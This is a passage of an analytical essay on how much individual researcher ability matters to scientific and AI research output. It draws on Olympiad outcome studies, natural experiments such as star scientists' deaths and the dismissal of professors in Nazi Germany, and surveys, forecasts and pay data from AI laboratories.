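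Agarwal and Gaule compared Olympiad participants from the same country and year. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications, 4.3% more citations and a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics. At that rate, a score one SD (11 points) higher goes with about 1.3 times as many publications and 1.6 times as many citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

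These multipliers are hard to interpret because most participants never published any mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule added one to everyone's count before taking logarithms, so going from no papers to one counts as much as going from nine to 19. Much of the measured gain may therefore come from more people becoming mathematicians. Among participants from high-income countries, 26% took a doctorate in mathematics, and the average logarithm of publications plus one was 0.53. If nearly all the papers came from people with doctorates, the average for that group was about 2.0. An extra Olympiad point raises the share with doctorates by 1.1 percentage points, which by itself would add 0.022 to the overall average, out of a total gain of 0.027 per point. On these assumptions, about four fifths of the gain comes from more people entering mathematics and one fifth from mathematicians producing more.

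The publication database covers only mathematics, so a gold medallist who spent her career at an AI laboratory would appear to have produced almost nothing. An AI company that has already hired two mathematicians should also care less about how well their scores predicted whether they would enter the field.

Among people who did become mathematicians, the differences are larger at the very top. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists who had mathematics doctorates with about 9,000 people who had doctorates from ten leading departments. The gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Only about nine of the 4,710 participants won one, so a few more or fewer winners could change the ratio considerably.

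As in the model of independent attempts, a modest difference in average quality produces a huge difference in how often people reach a very high standard, so a ratio of 50 doesn't mean that gold medallists are 50 times as productive. If 1 in 1,000 graduates of the leading departments reached the standard for a Fields Medal, and 1 in 20 gold medallists did, the two groups' averages would be only 1.4 SD apart on a bell curve.

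### Equal scores in rich and poor countries

Among people with the same Olympiad score, those from low-income countries later had about 29% fewer publications and 43% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule report 34% and 56%, but they read these percentages directly from differences in logarithms. The gap is as large as the one associated with scoring 12 points lower, which is slightly more than one standard deviation.

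Participants from low-income countries were 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that medallists among them had instead gone into other academic fields or visible jobs in industry. They estimate that participants as a whole would have produced 10% more papers and received 17% more citations if those from poorer countries had matched those from rich ones.

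Weak universities and lack of money are plausible causes, but students in poorer countries might also have trained harder for the competition because success could win them a university place. In that case, their scores would indicate less mathematical ability, or less interest in mathematics for its own sake, than equal scores from richer countries. If the main cause is lack of opportunity, scholarships for people with high scores could be a cheap way to get more research. The effect of ability on research output would also depend on where a person works, so an estimate from rich countries wouldn't apply everywhere.

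### Beyond the tested range

Some children in the precocious youth study got the highest possible SAT score at 13, and the maximum Olympiad score is 42, so neither study can distinguish among people whose ability exceeds the test's maximum. Lubinski and Benbow often say that the top 1% contains more than a third of the whole range of ability, from an IQ of about 137 to over 200. That claim depends on how IQ is scaled, since on a bell curve we would expect nobody alive to reach 200.

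The highest scorers are also probably less exceptional as adults than their scores suggest. Children who score extremely high on one test tend to be both able and lucky, and some just developed early. If scores at 13 correlate at 0.8 with adult ability, a group that averages 4.0 SD above the mean on the test will average 3.2 SD above it as adults, an IQ of about 148. The groups would then differ less in adult ability than in test scores, so each SD of adult ability would correspond to a somewhat larger difference in research outcomes than the studies suggest.

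Olympiad points can't easily be converted into IQ either. If 11 points correspond to one SD of mathematical ability in the general population, each SD multiplies citations by 1.6. If they correspond to a third of an SD, which is plausible in such a select group, the multiplier is about 4. A gain of 3 SD would multiply citations by about 4 in the first case and by nearly 70 in the second. Nobody has observed enough people at that level to say which is closer, or whether the multiplier stays constant. The studies also compare different people, so the pattern might not hold for a person whose ability was artificially raised.

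### Do other traits add to ability or multiply its effect?

Lewis Terman, who began a study of gifted children in the 1920s, tested and rejected two future Nobel Prize winners: William Shockley, who later proposed the eight hurdles, and Luis Alvarez. Terman's test was mainly verbal, and Lubinski and Benbow think a maths test would have identified both.

The type of ability people have strongly affects what they do with it. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 people for more than 25 years and recorded their total SAT scores and the difference between their maths and verbal scores. People stronger in maths tended towards science and technology, and those stronger in verbal reasoning towards writing. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, a summary of this research, concludes that people's level of ability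 predicts how much they achieve and their relative strengths predict the field they achieve it in.

Spatial ability, such as being able to picture how a solid object would look when turned, also helps predict the kind of success people have. As teenagers, 563 of the study's members took spatial tests. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a publication. Lubinski and Benbow sorted these 160 by type of achievement: patents, or publications in the humanities and social sciences, in biology and medicine, or in the other sciences and engineering. Maths and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation among the four types, and spatial scores for another 7.5%. Everyone in this comparison had already succeeded at something, so it can't show whether spatial ability also predicts how much a person will achieve.

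Among 432 members, SAT scores accounted for 10% of the variation in whether they took a degree in science, the humanities or something else. A questionnaire about their values at age 13 accounted for another 13%. Interests therefore mattered at least as much as differences in test scores in determining who entered science, but this evidence has the same limitation, because everyone in the group was able enough to do so.

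Evidence on conscientiousness and hard work is less direct. Studies of eminent scientists often find unusual persistence, but they rarely include equally persistent people who failed. Among students at elite graduate programmes in science and engineering, those who later became leaders in their fields preferred and worked longer hours than the rest. Senior jobs may require longer hours, so some of the difference could be a result of success.

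None of these findings shows whether the traits' effects add or multiply. Suppose people with average ability and average persistence publish two papers, and being high in either trait alone raises this to four. If the effects add, people high in both will publish six papers. If they multiply, those people will publish eight. Persistence would improve a prediction based on ability in either case, and the percentages above only measure improvements of this kind. Agarwal and Gaule don't test this either. They add up effects on the logarithm of output, which assumes that the effects of a person's score and country roughly multiply.

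Wai and Brown mention two findings that come closer. One study suggested that ability stops helping creativity above a certain level only in people with little openness to experience (curiosity about new ideas). If so, openness would make extra ability more useful, as a bottleneck model predicts. Another study found that children with below-average reasoning scores rarely had notable creative achievements later, and that many children with high scores had none. This could happen if achievement requires several traits at once, but also if the traits add up and only a high total leads to notable achievement.

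Working long hours is the trait most likely to multiply the effect of ability, since a more able researcher presumably gets more out of each extra hour. One could check this in the precocious youth data by dividing people in the same field into four groups, based on high or low early maths scores and long or short working hours, and comparing how many papers each group published.

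## What happened when leading scientists died, fled or arrived

A field that loses a leading scientist loses the papers she would have written. Other people may do worse without her help, and someone else may take over her questions, her funding and her post. Her value to the field is therefore

$$V = O + S - R$$

where $O$ is her own output, $S$ is what she adds to other people's output, and $R$ is the work that others do only if she is absent. Publication records and test scores are mainly evidence about $O$.

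A sudden death or a political purge removes a scientist for reasons unrelated to how her colleagues' work was going, so if their output then changes, her absence is probably the cause. Economists call such events natural experiments. Simply comparing a star's collaborators with other scientists wouldn't measure $S$, because able scientists choose able collaborators.

### The collaborators of scientists who died

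Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. They started from 10,349 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their citations, grants, patents or prizes. Of these, 248 died at 67 or younger while still doing research, and the study excluded the 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The remaining stars died at 57 on average, and each had about 47 coauthors on the staff of American medical schools.

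For nearly all of the 5,267 coauthors, Azoulay and colleagues found a scientist at a similar career stage who had been publishing at a similar rate but whose star coauthor had lived. They compared how many papers the two published per year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

After a star's death, her coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group, or by 5.3% excluding papers they wrote with the star. The drop took three or four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of recovering. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned invented dates of death to the comparison group and found no effect.

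A 5.3% fall across 47 coauthors equals the loss of all the independent work of about 2.5 of them. By the time they died, the stars had published about 1.6 times as many papers as their average coauthor. By this rough comparison, a star added at least as much to other people's output as she produced herself. However, the comparison uses career totals instead of yearly output, and it counts a paper twice if two of the 47 wrote it together.

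The loss of skills that nobody else on joint projects had doesn't seem to explain why coauthors did worse after a star died. The average coauthor had last published with the star nine years before the death, and those who had worked with the star recently did hardly worse than the rest. Losing the star's help with grants doesn't seem to explain it either, because coauthors lost no more when the star had ties to the panels that award money at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Working at the same institution as the star also made no measurable difference.

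Coauthors who worked on the same subject as the star lost more output. Azoulay and colleagues compared the keywords on papers that the star and each coauthor had written separately. The quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17% of their output, and the others lost about 6%. (Azoulay and colleagues give a figure of 12.2% for the first group, but that seems to be only the difference between the two groups.) The star's standing may also have mattered. Coauthors of the most highly cited stars lost about 11%, and coauthors of the other stars lost 3%, though the difference could be chance. The size of a star's grants made little difference.

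Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. If so, abler researchers have a larger $S$ as well as a larger $O$, and output records that credit people only with their own papers understate the returns to ability. The study's main weakness is that every scientist who died was eminent, so we can't tell how much of the loss would also follow the death of an ordinary coauthor.

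### The outsiders who came in afterwards

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed research topics instead of people. They studied 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, this time including those who died after a long illness. For each paper that a star had led in her last five years, an algorithm collected other papers on closely related subjects. This produced 3,076 subfields, averaging about 76 papers each when the star died. The comparison group was 31,142 subfields built the same way around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

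Papers by the star's past collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Suppose a subfield would have produced 100 papers a year, not counting the star's own. Collaborators write about 11% of papers in these subfields, so their output would fall from 11 papers to about 9, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total would rise to about 105, consistent with the 5.2% overall increase that Azoulay and colleagues estimate, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

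So collaborators can suffer a lasting loss while the subfield keeps growing. Their loss looks larger here (20.7%) than in *Superstar Extinction* (8.2%) because this figure covers only their papers on the star's subject, while the earlier one covers a coauthor's papers on every subject. Some collaborators presumably moved to other topics.

Judged by citations, the new papers were unusually good. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% of all biomedical papers of their year rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere.

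Stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on an NIH grant panel, and three had been journal editors. Subfields grew by about 13% more than their comparisons after losing a star with above-average citations, and by about 4% more after losing one with fewer. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Entry also seemed weaker where a star left many collaborators on grant panels, but they warn that such comparisons between subfields are only correlational. In a working-paper version, they conclude that stars tend to stay on top of their fields "a bit too long".

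Outsiders may instead have stayed away because they expected the star to solve the interesting problems first. In that case her presence did no harm, but she was easier to replace than her record suggested.

The growth doesn't show that subfields are better off without their stars, because the figures leave out the star's own papers. If she had been writing more than five a year for every 100 by other people, her subfield still shrank. The outsiders would also have been working on something else if she had lived, and the study doesn't measure what their old fields lost, which is its main weakness as evidence about science as a whole.

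Both studies also cover people who died after completing most of their careers, and others could still use the ideas they had published. Losing a scientist at 60 may have a very different effect from never having had her. Newton published the law of gravitation 40 years before he died, so a study of physics after his death could not measure the value of that discovery.

### Professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

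In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from public posts, including those at universities. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals to study how losing professors affected their doctoral students, colleagues and departments.

Waldinger (2010) studied mathematics students in *Quality matters*. In 1933 and 1934, the government dismissed 41 (about 18%) of the 224 mathematicians entitled to lecture at German universities. Those dismissed had produced 47% of the profession's recent output, measured by papers in leading journals, weighted by later citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, including Richard Courant, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Most of those dismissed soon left the country, so they could no longer supervise their students, even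 unofficially.

Waldinger followed 690 people who earned doctorates between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' prospects changed in departments that lost professors and in departments that didn't. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations, and the table shows his estimates of the effect of raising that quality by one standard deviation.

| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of one SD higher quality |
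|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and shrinking departments alone don't explain them, because quality and size often moved in opposite directions. In 10 of the 18 departments that lost mathematicians, average quality rose because those who left had fewer citations than those who stayed. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), careers suffered most among students who had worked under highly cited professors.

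The estimates could reflect more than teaching. A famous supervisor also writes influential references and introduces students to other mathematicians, so some students may have lost careers even though they learned just as much. Waldinger notes that most of the posts stayed empty for years. The state had officially retired the professors and didn't want to pay both a pension and a new salary. The students' losses therefore show the effect of losing leading scientists when most of them aren't replaced for years. A university that could hire freely would probably lose less.

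### Why colleagues' output held up

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied the professors who stayed. He used records of all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to compare those whose departments had lost people with those whose departments hadn't. He found no evidence that losing local colleagues lowered a scientist's output, even when those colleagues were among the best in their field.

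This comparison is stronger because the dismissals didn't follow earlier quarrels within departments. Onozuka (小野塚, 2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of the study, points out that scientists often didn't know whether a colleague had a Jewish grandparent, so they had probably worked together normally before 1933. The main weakness is that those who stayed may also have benefited, for example by taking over equipment or students from dismissed colleagues. This could hide a real loss of ideas.

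An earlier version of the research, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, attributes the contrast with students to differences in professional contacts. Established professors can exchange ideas with specialists elsewhere, so local colleagues matter less to them than to doctoral students who haven't yet joined a network outside the university.

Professors did suffer when they lost coauthors. In that version, losing a coauthor of average quality lowered a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The pattern was the same after the American deaths. Coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more output than those elsewhere, but coauthors who worked on the same subject as the star lost much more than those who didn't. Established scientists seem to benefit from people who work on their problems, wherever those people are. It is much less clear whether sharing a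 department helps them.

A department's output can still fall sharply when its remaining members do no worse, because the total includes the missing person's own work, $O$, whereas a study of her colleagues measures only $S$. German mathematics lost scientists responsible for 47% of its output, and it would have lost that 47% even if everyone who stayed had been as productive as before.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compared the dismissal of scientists with the damage from Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 SD, and the effect lasted for decades, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only about 0.05 SD, and departments recovered. Losing star scientists did much more damage than the average dismissal, which Waldinger attributes to their role in attracting other good scientists. Departments that lost their stars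 kept hiring weaker people long after the dismissals.

This doesn't show that people always matter more than equipment. Buildings are only part of what a scientist works with, and a mathematician in the 1940s could work without most of them. Equal percentage losses can also differ in cost, since rebuilding a tenth of a department's rooms may be much cheaper than replacing a tenth of its scientists.

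### Scientists who arrived

Many of the dismissed scientists ended up in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, studied the chemists among them, comparing patents by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

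The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to prepare for an American career, and still found a substantial increase. It came mostly from inventors new to these fields, as those already there didn't become noticeably more productive. This matches what happened in Germany, where the loss of professors hurt their students but hardly affected their colleagues. However, some of the newcomers may have left other fields, and losses there would make the gain to American invention as a whole smaller than 31%.

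Many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they had a very different effect from the earlier wave of arrivals. Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from American mathematics and was strong in different specialities. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, could therefore compare American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped with the newcomers' to those whose specialities didn't.

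American mathematicians in the overlapping specialities published less after 1992 and were less likely to write a very highly cited paper. More of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers may have made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. A likely reason is that university posts and journal space didn't grow to match the number of mathematicians.

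For example, suppose a country has posts for 100 mathematicians, who each write one good paper a year. Ten newcomers who each write two replace ten of them. Total output rises from 100 papers to 110, while the original group's output falls to 90. Each newcomer writes two papers but adds only one, because $R$ is one. With ten extra posts, each would have added two.

Publication counts are a weak measure here because journals have limited space, so one person's paper can keep out another's even if both contain something useful. The Americans may have gone on learning things that they could no longer publish in good journals. But losing a research post harms the person who had it, and probably mathematics too.

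### What the events separate

None of the studies measures all of $O$, $S$ and $R$ for the same scientists. Their results differ partly because they count different things.

| What the study counts | The scientist's own output | Her effect on others | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by a dead star's coauthors, without her | Left out | Included for coauthors | New partners only |
| Papers in a dead star's subfield, without hers | Left out | Included | Included, but not what outsiders stopped doing elsewhere |
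| Careers of students whose department lost professors | Left out | Included for students | Very little, since posts stayed empty |
| Output of professors who stayed | Left out | Included for local colleagues | Only any resources they took over |
| Output of whole departments | Included | Included within the department | Included |
| American patents in émigrés' fields | Largely left out | Included | Not what newcomers stopped doing elsewhere |
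| Output of Americans in Soviet specialities | Left out | Included, together with displacement | Shows who lost their place |

The evidence that $S$ is positive is strongest for students and for people working on the same problem. The evidence on $R$ is more mixed, because $R$ depends on whether posts, money or attention become available when someone leaves, and whether anyone is ready to use them.

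All of this evidence comes from outside AI, so its relevance to AI research has to be inferred. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where very large teams share expensive equipment. The leading AI laboratories are organised more like particle physics in this respect.

An AI laboratory with limited compute most resembles American mathematics after 1992, except that its researchers compete for experiments rather than posts. If the superstar in Epoch AI's example takes over the very good researcher's ten experiments, the laboratory gets three insights instead of two, so she adds only one. If she later leaves, he can use the compute again at once, whereas the posts in German mathematics stayed empty. Her value would then depend heavily on whether she also helps colleagues choose better experiments.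 Evidence from the German professors is a poor guide to that, because people training one model together are more like coauthors than professors who merely share a department.

The situation of a small alignment field looks more like that of the German doctoral students and the American chemists, since it has many newcomers and few experienced people to train them. Losing a good supervisor could do lasting damage that wouldn't appear in her established colleagues' work, and a strong researcher who arrives could draw others into her area. But the results from the life sciences suggest that if one person dominates a small area, people from the much larger field of machine learning may stay away, including some who might have brought better ideas. If money for alignment posts doesn't grow, new arrivals will displace people there too.

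Moves between AI companies are hard to use as a test of how much individual researchers matter, because researchers choose when to leave. Someone may go because her project is failing, or because it has succeeded and rivals want her. In either case, the old team's output might have changed even if she had stayed.

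## What AI laboratories say and pay

Several forecasters have asked people at AI laboratories how much difference a researcher's ability makes. The answers are guesses, but they are about AI itself, unlike the evidence from physics or medicine. Pay is also evidence, because companies that bid for researchers back their opinions with money. Nearly all of this evidence concerns capabilities research.

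### If everyone were as good as the best

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the most direct estimate. It supports AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed up progress. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times (another passage gives about 6.5). Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 beforehand. For research taste alone, excluding engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25 times.

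A real company already employs its best people, so it would gain less than 6.25 times from bringing everyone else up to their level. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the gain at 2.5 times, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 5. They got this figure by assuming that a real company is halfway, in multiplicative terms, between the all-median company and the all-best one. It would then be 2.5 times as fast as the all-median company, and the all-best company would be 2.5 times as fast as it. No survey respondent gave the 2.5 figure.

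The survey question is about upgrading the whole staff at once, so neither number measures the value of one exceptional researcher. If a company has 1,000 median researchers and its progress depends on their total output, adding one person who is 6.25 times as productive would speed it up by about 0.6%. If she also chose the experiments everyone else ran, she might account for much of the difference between the two imaginary companies. The survey can't be used to distinguish between these cases.

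The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since it consists of eight friends of two forecasters. None of them has seen a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher. The people they were comparing had also all passed a demanding selection process. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading laboratory has at least 3 times and possibly 10 times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide.

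The figure of 2.5 has a large effect on Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. They predict that AI systems as good as the best human researcher, but 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous, would make software progress 25 times as fast. One of their methods multiplies factors of 7 for speed, 3 for numbers and 2.5 for ability, then reduces the product to 26 because copies of one system share the same blind spots. Another method starts from interviews with five other researchers and gives 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland are surprised that the results are so close, but both methods use the same 2.5, so the agreement is not evidence for that figure. If the true figure were 1.25, both results would halve.

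### A factor of 3.7 in research taste

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It defines research taste broadly, as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Research effort is then

$$\text{research effort} = T \times X$$

where $T$ is the average taste of the company's researchers and $X$ is the rate at which they get experiments done, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Both of these have diminishing returns. With the model's default values, doubling coding labour and compute together raises $X$ by only 41% to 57%, whereas doubling taste doubles research effort. A company without better taste would need three or four times as much of both to get the same result. The model therefore assumes from the start that good judgement is a way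 round a shortage of compute.

Taste follows a log-normal distribution in the model. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SD above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by

$$3.7^{1/3.1} \approx 1.53$$

or by 1.55 if we round the distance to 3 SD. The best of 1,000 researchers is on average 0.73 SD further above the mean than the best of 100, so she should have about $1.53^{0.73}$, or 1.4, times as much taste. A company that could observe taste perfectly would gain that much by choosing from ten times as many applicants.

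These differences are not extreme. The top 1% of researchers would have about 2.9% of all the taste in the company. The personal factor $Q$ in physicists' citation records varies by almost the same amount, with a multiplier of about 1.6 per SD and a top 1% share of 3.1%. This similarity makes 3.7 look plausible, but it could be a coincidence, since $Q$ also includes a physicist's reputation and the citation habits in their speciality.

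AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. A survey of 12 people provides a little evidence about the shape of the curve. If each SD multiplies taste by the same factor, and the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median's taste, she should have about 2.2 times the taste of someone at the 90th percentile. The respondents' answers fitted this pattern. In the median response, the gain per SD near the top was 1.01 times the gain per SD over the whole upper half, assuming a population of 1,000, or 0.95 times assuming a population of 100. One of the modellers advised taking the survey "with a huge grain of salt". The survey supports a constant multiplier among people like those the respondents had in mind, but this doesn't show that 3.7 is the correct value.

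It does not support extending the curve far beyond the best people alive. At 9 standard deviations above the median, the formula gives about 50 times the median taste. One reader of the model said he had no idea whether that was right. The modeller replied that the full model includes a limit on taste, so growth slows near that limit, and that the exponential is a good approximation mainly around the human range.

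Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier forecast was bolder. They speculated that if there were 1,000 Earths, or a million, someone on one of them would have about 10 times the research taste of the best person today. On a bell curve, the best person on 1,000 Earths would be only about 1 SD above the best person on this one, and the best on a million Earths about 1.9 SD above. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.53, those two people would have 1.5 and 2.2 times as much taste. The multiplier should be larger if people in general vary more than laboratory staff do. If the SD in the population is three times the SD inside a laboratory, the figures rise to about 3.5 and 10. The guess of 10 is therefore possible, but it requires favourable assumptions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland call it highly speculative.

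The reader also doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. In a company of 1,000, replacing the three best researchers with median ones would lower the average by less than 1%, yet those three may decide what hundreds of others work on. The modeller replied that the team had meant to use something other than the mean but ran out of time.

The averaging rule also conflicts with the earlier forecast. Under the new model's assumed spread of taste, a real company's average is only 9% above its median, so raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply the company's taste by about 3.4. If a real company were already halfway to the all-best one, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in the earlier forecast, the multiplier would be about 1.9. The right figure depends on how much a laboratory already benefits from its best people's judgement, and neither survey included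 a question about that.

In the new model, the ratio between top and median researchers helps determine whether AI systems that improve their own research taste would progress faster and faster without more compute or better coding. This happens in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts less weight on superhuman taste but still predicts that AI will do nearly all AI research by late 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

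### Nine hundred times as much labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of each employee, equal in ability but 30 times as fast, had joined their company, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Labour would rise 900-fold, but the researchers expected overall progress to speed up only 2 to 20 times. Most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

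The interviewers also asked about ways to get more out of the same compute. The table shows each researcher's answers as multiples of the current speed. The last two columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 | a gain, but below 1.5 to 2 | above 1.5 to 2 |
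| 3 | 20 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

The researchers disagreed most about whether better judgement could make up for scarce compute. One argued that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, because noisy results limit what they can learn from past experiments. Another thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, so a company that chose better would run more of the rare, most valuable experiments. Both views could be right if the best experiments are extremely valuable but nobody can recognise them beforehand. A record of brilliant choices would then mostly reflect luck, and research taste would be worth little.

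The interviews suggest that more people of the same ability would be a poor replacement for better ones, though they don't directly measure returns to ability, since the imaginary copies are no abler than the people they copy. Kokotajlo and Lifland average the five estimates of overall progress to get a speedup of about 5 times, then double this to get the effect on software alone. If a 900-fold rise in labour makes software progress 10 times as fast, and each doubling of labour speeds progress by the same factor, a company would need about 15 times its present labour to match the 2.5-fold gain from making everyone as good as the best. This calculation relies on guesses from two very small groups, and the guesses aren't always consistent. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the researchers' estimates for separate improvements, they got an average of 14 times, not 5.

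Forethought used existing contacts to recruit the five researchers it interviewed, and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress. The interviews also predate most of the recent growth in computing budgets. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute may still be scarce, because the experiments that matter at the largest scale have also grown more expensive.

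Other researchers have described compute as a softer limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, compared with the 10% expected if output depended on compute alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess 40% for researchers at leading laboratories, whose work uses more compute. When 185 people on Twitter estimated their speed with ten times as much compute, the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times their current speed. Researchers evidently expect to adapt to the compute they have, and more able researchers may adapt better.

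### Important decisions that take little time

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. Six said that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important to a project, though their descriptions suggest that these take little time. Engineering and debugging take much longer. One participant said that if you pick an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too.

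The time a task takes is therefore a poor guide to the value of being good at it. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, including one week spent choosing what to test. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who could choose instantly would finish only 5% sooner. If she still takes a week but chooses a question whose answer is worth twice as much, she doubles the value of all 20 weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same reasoning against the claim that slow tasks must hold back AI progress. An AI system that chose much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress even if running them took as long as before.

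This works only if a team can run more valuable experiments with the same compute. A researcher with excellent taste might conclude that the most useful experiment needs ten times the compute her team has, and her judgement would then make the shortage more pressing.

Three of Owen's participants raised a different problem with compute. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and a laboratory might prefer to use those chips for experiments or larger models. Human researchers don't compete with experiments for chips, although their salaries come out of the same budget as the chips.

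### How a small advantage becomes a large salary

In May 2026, Epoch AI roughly estimated that postdoctoral AI researchers earn around $50,000 a year, typical researchers at leading laboratories about $1 million, and superstars over $30 million. The figures for superstars are the least reliable because they come from news reports, which tend to cover the most spectacular offers.

These ratios may come largely from the superstar effect, which the economist Sherwin Rosen described in *The Economics of Superstars*, so they are not a reliable measure of differences in ability. The effect requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that several weaker people can't replace a better one.

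Both conditions may hold in AI. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a few models, so one improvement can reach every user. And because compute is limited, two researchers who pick slightly worse experiments can't easily replace one who picks better ones.

Suppose a company's model earns $20 billion a year and the company has one opening for someone to direct its experiments. One candidate would raise the model's earnings by 2%, or $400 million, and several others would each raise them by 1.9%, or $380 million. If the others will accept $1 million, the company should be willing to pay the best candidate up to

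$$w_1 = w_2 + V(q_1 - q_2) = \$1\text{ million} + \$20\text{ billion} \times (0.020 - 0.019) = \$21\text{ million}$$

where $w$ is pay, $q$ is the proportional improvement and $V$ is what the model earns. She is 5% better and could earn 21 times as much. Her actual pay depends on whether another company bids against this one.

The same arithmetic applies to savings. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to an annual rate of almost $40 billion. If a quarter of that paid for research compute, which is only an assumption, a researcher whose judgement reduced the compute needed by 1% would save about $100 million a year.

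Epoch AI concludes that we should expect large differences in pay even if superstars were only slightly better than the average postdoc. This conclusion seems too strong. A small advantage would lead to much higher pay only if it were rare, because if fifty people had it, competition between them would lower their pay. Employers would also have to notice it, and a 5% difference in research judgement would be very hard to detect from a few years of team projects. Companies that pay 30 times as much must believe they can identify the best people, which would be easier if the differences were large.

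Pay could also understate differences in ability. A researcher who likes her colleagues or believes in her employer's mission may turn down a higher offer and be paid much less than her work is worth to the company. Pay differences therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on differences in ability.

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salary differences as one reason to think that research taste varies a lot. The superstar effect makes this a weak reason. The salary differences may also have influenced the answers to their survey, since people who know that a colleague earns 30 times as much will more easily believe that she is much better.

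### Secrets, management and racing

Companies may also be paying for what a researcher knows. Someone who has spent three years at a leading laboratory remembers the results of expensive experiments, including the failures, and a rival that hires her can avoid repeating them. An equally able researcher from a university would be worth less to the rival. The premium for her knowledge should shrink as it goes out of date, whereas a premium for ability should last.

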